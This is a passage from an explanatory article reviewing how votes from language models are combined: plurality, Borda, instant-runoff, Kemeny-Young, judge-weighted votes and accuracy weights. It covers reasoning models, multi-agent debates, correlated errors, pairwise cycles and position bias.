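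Their results include a method called "Borda" that ranks whole responses by confidence and weights each response's single answer by the response's rank, so it isn't the Borda count. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* uses the same formula. In its simplest form, the most confident of eight responses counts as eight votes and the least confident as one. A good result for this rule isn't evidence about ballots that rank several answers.

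### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they make fewer mistakes on older tests. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one response and 99.6% with 15. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 responses, which is one question out of 250. Loo used a second model to choose the final answer, so the study didn't test vote counting directly, but no counting method could have added much to a score of 98%.

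Harder tests leave more room for improvement, but they also show a problem for voting, because a reasoning model's wrong answers to a problem tend to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight responses per problem on five tests and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond.

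Reasoning also made the model right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the responses were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight responses removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi then tried to improve on plain voting by giving more weight to confident responses. He tested seven versions of this across eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted votes chose the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time. Hua and colleagues also found little gain from weighting votes by confidence. For Qwen3-8B, it added less than a point on each of the three mathematics competitions and on GPQA Diamond. Their own method gained more because it lets confidence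 overturn a much larger lead in votes. They also used 32 responses per question, compared with Althoubi's eight, and different measures of confidence.

Althoubi's experiment changes how much each vote counts but doesn't ask the model for second choices, so it doesn't show how ranked ballots would do. Its findings still give some reason to expect ranked ballots to help less than Wang and colleagues found. On a multiple-choice question with up to five options, instant-runoff and reciprocal rank cannot reject an answer that five of eight responses put first, and a model that tends to repeat the same wrong answer will produce more wrong majorities of this kind. Borda could reject them if the right answer were usually second, but it would also reject some correct majorities. Asking Qwen3 for rankings with its reasoning on and then off would show whether Borda rejects wrong majorities more often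 than correct ones.

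## Does ranked voting help when several models vote?

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes, but responses from one model often contain the same ones. Developers therefore build systems of several agents, which are language models that each work on a task and then debate or vote. The agents may be different models or copies of one model with different instructions.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, made an early case for ranked voting in multi-agent LLM systems. Most of the 52 systems they surveyed either let one agent decide, such as a "leader" or "judge", or held a vote, and every system that voted used some form of plurality. Zhao and colleagues objected that plurality fails the Condorcet criterion and Arrow's independence condition, and they wrote a program called GEDI that counts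 agents' rankings under several voting rules.

Those tests concern fairness between candidates. Fairness between exam answers doesn't matter, so the tests are relevant here only if the rules that pass them pick the right answer more often.

Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of the same model rank the options in the same multiple-choice questions without communicating. The experiment covered eight models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4, and three tests: MMLU, which covers many subjects and has four options per question; the harder MMLU-Pro; and ARC-Challenge. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight models.

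| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ballot picked at random | 64.4% | 35.1% | 80.9% |
| Plurality | 66.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Instant-runoff | 66.5% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Borda | 66.4% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| Bucklin | 66.5% | 36.3% | 82.2% |
| Minimax | 66.4% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Ranked pairs | 66.5% | 36.5% | 82.4% |

Voting gained one or two points over a single ballot, and the choice of voting rule made little difference. Individual models sometimes showed larger differences. On MMLU-Pro, Borda beat plurality by 2.3 points with Llama-3-8B and by 2.0 with GPT-3.5, but lost by 1.6 with GLM-4-9B. GPT-4 gained the most on MMLU, with 6.9 points from plurality and 6.3 from each of the ranked rules.

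GEDI also compares plurality with the other rules on the same ballots, which Wang and colleagues' study of ranked self-consistency did not do. Its plurality vote counts only the first places on those ballots, and the lower rankings add almost nothing. This makes it more likely that much of Wang and colleagues' gain came from their prompt, although the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

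The lower rankings were more useful for ruling answers out. Borda and ranked pairs were among the best at keeping the right answer in the top two or three, and plurality did worse. This fits the simulations in which Borda scores picked the best shortlists. Plurality held up well when Zhao and colleagues replaced some voters with agents that voted at random. Under most rules, accuracy held steady until about four of the ten ballots were random.

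Letting an eleventh agent read the ballots and decide averaged 63.3% accuracy on MMLU, slightly worse than picking one ballot at random. The deciding agent often trusted the ballots too much. When given random ballots, Qwen-2-72B scored 39.5% on MMLU, compared with 69.7% for a single ordinary ballot.

### Debates between agents

GEDI's voters did not talk to each other. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that debate before deciding, and changed only the decision rule between experiments. Three agents, all running Llama 3 8B, each had an expert role suited to the question. After three rounds of discussion, they voted on the solutions they had proposed. If the vote was tied, they discussed for another round and voted again.

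| Task | Simple vote | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.3 ± 1.8 | 49.2 ± 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.0 ± 2.7 | 33.1 ± 4.6 |
| GPQA | 30.5 ± 0.9 | 27.3 ± 3.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 ± 0.5 | 58.0 ± 0.8 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.5 ± 0.9 | 56.2 ± 3.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 55.2 ± 1.5 | 52.5 ± 0.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which is scored by overlap with the correct text. The spreads are standard deviations over three runs. Ranked voting did worse than the simple vote on four tasks and better on two. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and StrategyQA, the gap is smaller than the spread of the ranked results, so it may be due to chance. On the other three tasks, the gap is larger than either spread, and the simple vote did better on two of them.

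With only three voters, ranked ballots can add little to a simple vote. Kaesberg and colleagues describe their ranked rule as choosing the solution with the best ranks overall, which sounds like a Borda count. If there are three solutions and two of the three agents rank solution A first, A gets at least 4 points and no rival can get more than 4. The lower ranks therefore matter mainly when each agent puts a different solution first. A simple vote is then tied and the agents resume their discussion, while ranked ballots can often pick a winner immediately. In these experiments, deciding sooner didn't generally produce better answers.

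The choice between voting and consensus mattered far more than the choice of voting rule. Under the consensus rules, the agents revise one shared answer until enough of them agree. On the murder mysteries, the voting rules averaged 54.8% and the consensus rules 28.4%. Consensus was better on the three knowledge tests, by 1.3 to 4.9 points. Approval voting failed to reach a decision in 59% of debates because the agents tended to approve every solution.

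*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compares similar rules on a task without a single right answer. Four agents tutor a simulated student. One breaks the problem into steps, one corrects misconceptions, one encourages the student, and one prompts them to reflect. At each turn, every agent proposes a reply, comments on the others without knowing who wrote them, and revises its own. Then they vote. The ranked vote is a Borda count, and in the cumulative vote each agent divides 25 points among the proposals.

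| Rule | Final votes left tied | Turns won by the reflection agent | Student's gain on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10% | 89 of 222 | +0.06 |
| Ranked | 5% | 43 of 223 | +0.04 |
| Cumulative | 3% | 113 of 236 | +0.04 |
| Approval | 14% | 70 of 234 | +0.10 |

The voting rule affected the winner much more here than in GEDI. The reflection agent won 40% of turns under the simple vote and 19% under Borda. That would happen if some voters put its replies first and the others put them near the bottom, as the voters in the 55-voter profile did with A. These agents have different priorities, so their vote resembles a public election more than a search for the right answer.

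A separate model scored the students' gains on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains don't show which rule is best, because each is based on only about 60 conversations with simulated students. A fixed order of priority among the agents also decided tied votes, which accounts for some of approval voting's result. All four voting rules did better than a single tutor, whose students lost 0.04.

### Models that rank one another

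Rankings are a more natural choice when the aim is to compare the models themselves. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without seeing which model wrote each one. Gao and colleagues combined the six rankings for each question and compared the result with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

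The table gives the average correlation for a set of general questions written by GPT-4. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's measure depends only on how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order.

| Ranking | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
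| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Instant-runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |
| Best single model | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Dodgson's rule picks the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Kemeny-Young had the highest Pearson correlation, and Dodgson's rule narrowly had the highest Kendall correlation. Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny-Young because it was also the most consistent across their other tests.

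The lead is small. The correlations vary widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 for Kemeny-Young, and the average ranks that Gao and colleagues report are consistent with a set of only 48 questions. Each average is therefore uncertain by about 0.08, which is more than the gap between Kemeny-Young and Borda. The comparison is also indirect, because a model that people prefer overall may not give the best answer to every question.

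The ballots agree with human opinion more often than not, so instant-runoff's negative scores need another explanation. A program that listed the models in order of elimination, with the first eliminated at the top, would produce scores like these. If that happened, the correct scores would be positive but still lower than the other rules' scores. Instant-runoff is in any case a poor way to order six candidates with six ballots, since most candidates get one first-place vote or none.

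Averaged over a whole test, the combined rankings come close to human opinion. On GSM8K's mathematics questions, the Kemeny-Young order matches Chatbot Arena on 14 of the 15 pairs of models. In Gao and colleagues' results, ranking the models by accuracy does better on MMLU, with a Kendall correlation of 0.894 against 0.733, although they say that Kemeny-Young beats it on every test.

Models also tended to rank their own answers too high. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0, while the other five models gave it 3.9. Including these self-rankings changed the Kemeny-Young results little, which Gao and colleagues credit to the method. But any method that gives each model one ballot in six would dilute the bias. A plain average of the six ranks would cut Haiku's advantage from 0.90 places to 0.15.

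Kemeny-Young came last in a different task. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) asked four models to name, in order, the three most important personal values expressed in each of 12 long interviews. They combined the answers of three models at a time and compared the results with the judgment of six experts. On F1, which measures how well the combined list overlaps with the experts' list, majority vote and Borda each gained 9.5 points over the average single model, and Kemeny-Young gained 8.2. On a measure that also rewards the right order, Borda gained 10.7, majority vote 10.3 and Kemeny-Young 7.8. With only 12 interviews, the 0.4-point difference between Borda and majority vote is too small to show that either is better.

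The baseline average for these gains includes one very weak model. Adding 9.5 points to the four models' average F1 of 46.0 gives about 55.5, slightly below the 56.6 that the best model, Qwen3, scored alone. The combined answers did beat Qwen3 on the measure that rewards order, by about 41 to 37.

### When one judge ranks the responses

Even after discussion, groups of agents often fail to choose a right answer that only a few of them found. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, gave 2,450 medical questions to groups of five agents that reviewed each other's answers. The groups scored 42.2%, compared with 41.1% for a majority vote without discussion, and used more than twice as much text. When the most common first answer was wrong and another agent had the right one, the group chose the most common answer 73% of the time.

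Ji and colleagues then tested a judge, a separate model call that ranks eight responses by the quality of their reasoning without seeing their final answers. The response in place r gets a weight of (9 − r) to the power t, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. With t = 0, every response counts equally, which is a majority vote. With t = 1, the weights run from 8 down to 1, which some papers on self-consistency call "Borda". With t = 2, they run from 64 down to 1. With t = 5, the judge's first choice always wins, because its weight of 32,768 exceeds the other seven weights combined.

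They applied these weights to 81,390 sets of stored responses to 16,278 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. With t from 2 to 4, the weighted vote combines the judge's ranking with the number of responses that agree, and it was right about 70.9% of the time.

The judge's value depended on how many of the model's responses to a question were correct:

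| Correct responses | Judge's first choice compared with majority vote |
|---|---|
| Some, but under 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Over 62.5%, but not all | −3.2 points |

The judge can choose a right answer that is outnumbered, but it also overturns some correct majorities. Its advantage shrinks as the number of responses per question grows, from 13.5 points with two responses to zero with 16.

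These gains may be larger than a user would see, because the prompt told each response to consider a different option first, which probably spread the votes more widely than ordinary sampling does. With its reasoning mode off, the model Mimo v2.5 scored only 20.3% by majority vote over 16 responses, but 57.7% when a judge chose among the same responses.

The ranking in this method comes from one voter, so a different rule for counting rankings would give the same result. The benefit comes from also using the quality of the written reasoning as evidence, which a count of answers leaves out.

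### Shared errors

Different models should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model, but the difference can be small. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judge models from seven developers three sets of 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. On the main set, where the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

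A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the number above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, and on a fourth in which judges choose the better of two responses, the best single judge beat the majority by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, but finding the best judge requires questions with known answers. Mixing developers didn't prevent shared errors, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated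 pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli tried two main alternatives to the majority vote. One weights judges by their accuracy on other questions, and the other estimates each judge's typical errors without using the correct answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and independent judges of the same quality. Kohli didn't test ranked rules. They could help only when the judges disagree on their first choice, because the Borda count, instant-runoff and every Condorcet method elect an answer that every judge ranks first, even if it's wrong.

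Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, got better results from weights. They prove that a majority vote is the best way to combine single answers if the voters are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If accuracy differs, a voter who is right with probability x should have a weight of

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

where K is the number of options. With four options, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.3 and one who is right 60% of the time has 1.5. The stronger voter outweighs two of the weaker ones but not three. That is fewer than with two options, because agreement between weak voters is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers they could have chosen.

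Ai and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree. Suppose three models are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on questions with two options. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits all three figures, so the method works without the correct answers. Models that make the same mistakes agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

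With the strongest model from each of four developers, weighting the votes raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.3% to 90.4%, though the best single model scored 91.0%. On the 13,886 questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote scored 24.8% and the majority vote 17.2%. The right answer can get at most two votes on these questions, so a majority vote can at best tie. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from two-against-two ties, which the weights settle in favour of the better pair of models.

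This also helps explain why weights improved Kohli's results so little. The nine judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%. Ai and colleagues' formula would give the best judge a weight of 1.6 and the weakest 1.3, and differences that small rarely change the result of a nine-judge vote. Weights can correct for unequal skill, but they do little about errors that equally good models share.

### Judgments that go round in circles

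Models are unreliable at ranking a long list in one go, so developers often ask them to compare two items at a time. The answers can then form a cycle even when only one model votes. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied this by testing three small open models on two tasks where the order has serious consequences: deciding which homeless households most need housing, and which emergency patients to treat first.

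Their measure is based on how many groups of three items form a cycle. A judge who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups on average. For long lists, the measure is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups that form a cycle, so a perfectly consistent judge scores 1 and one who tosses a coin scores about 0.

In the tests, r stayed about the same as lists grew, which suggests that the models contradicted themselves even about items that should have been easy to tell apart. If they had been inconsistent only about close calls, r would have fallen quickly, because most groups of three in a long list contain items that are far apart.

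The model with the most consistent comparisons didn't give the most repeatable rankings. Llama-3-8B produced the fewest cycles in all four sets of cases, but Qwen2.5-7B's rankings changed least when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the process with a new sample of pairs. Comparing more pairs made the final ranking more repeatable but didn't change the rate of cycles.

Changing the voting rule has limited benefit. If one judge compares each pair once, every contest ends 1 to 0, so minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method can settle a cycle only with a tie-break. Copeland's method and the Borda count reduce to counting wins. They may give a clear order, but the order of items in a cycle then depends on the rule, and so may a household's place in the queue. Repeating each comparison or using several judges gives the contests different margins, which a Condorcet method can use. It also shows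 which comparisons are uncertain, and a person could then review those.

### The order in which options appear

Models can also favour an option because of its position. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) cites earlier work in which the order of the answers affected how models voted, though stronger models were more consistent. Ai and colleagues measured the effect with two-option questions about which mothers would drop out of a health programme. GPT-3.5-turbo chose option A 76% of the time and the small Qwen2.5-3B 21%, while GPT-4o and Phi-4 were both close to 50%. Stronger models can have this bias too, since all nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards A when choosing between two responses, although the prompt warned them against it.

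Voting makes this bias worse if every voter gets the options in the same order. Suppose a model can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one and picks the second of two answers 79% of the time. A majority of nine copies will pick the second about 98% of the time. Ranked ballots don't help, because the bias moves the option in the favoured position up on every ballot.

Shuffling the options separately for each voter helps. The copies that can't work out the answer then choose each option half the time, so their votes tend to cancel out. Gao and colleagues shuffled the answers before their models ranked them, and Ji and colleagues did the same for their judge. When a model compares items in pairs, a developer can ask about each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the model changes its answer. Pairwise methods such as Copeland's can handle such ties.
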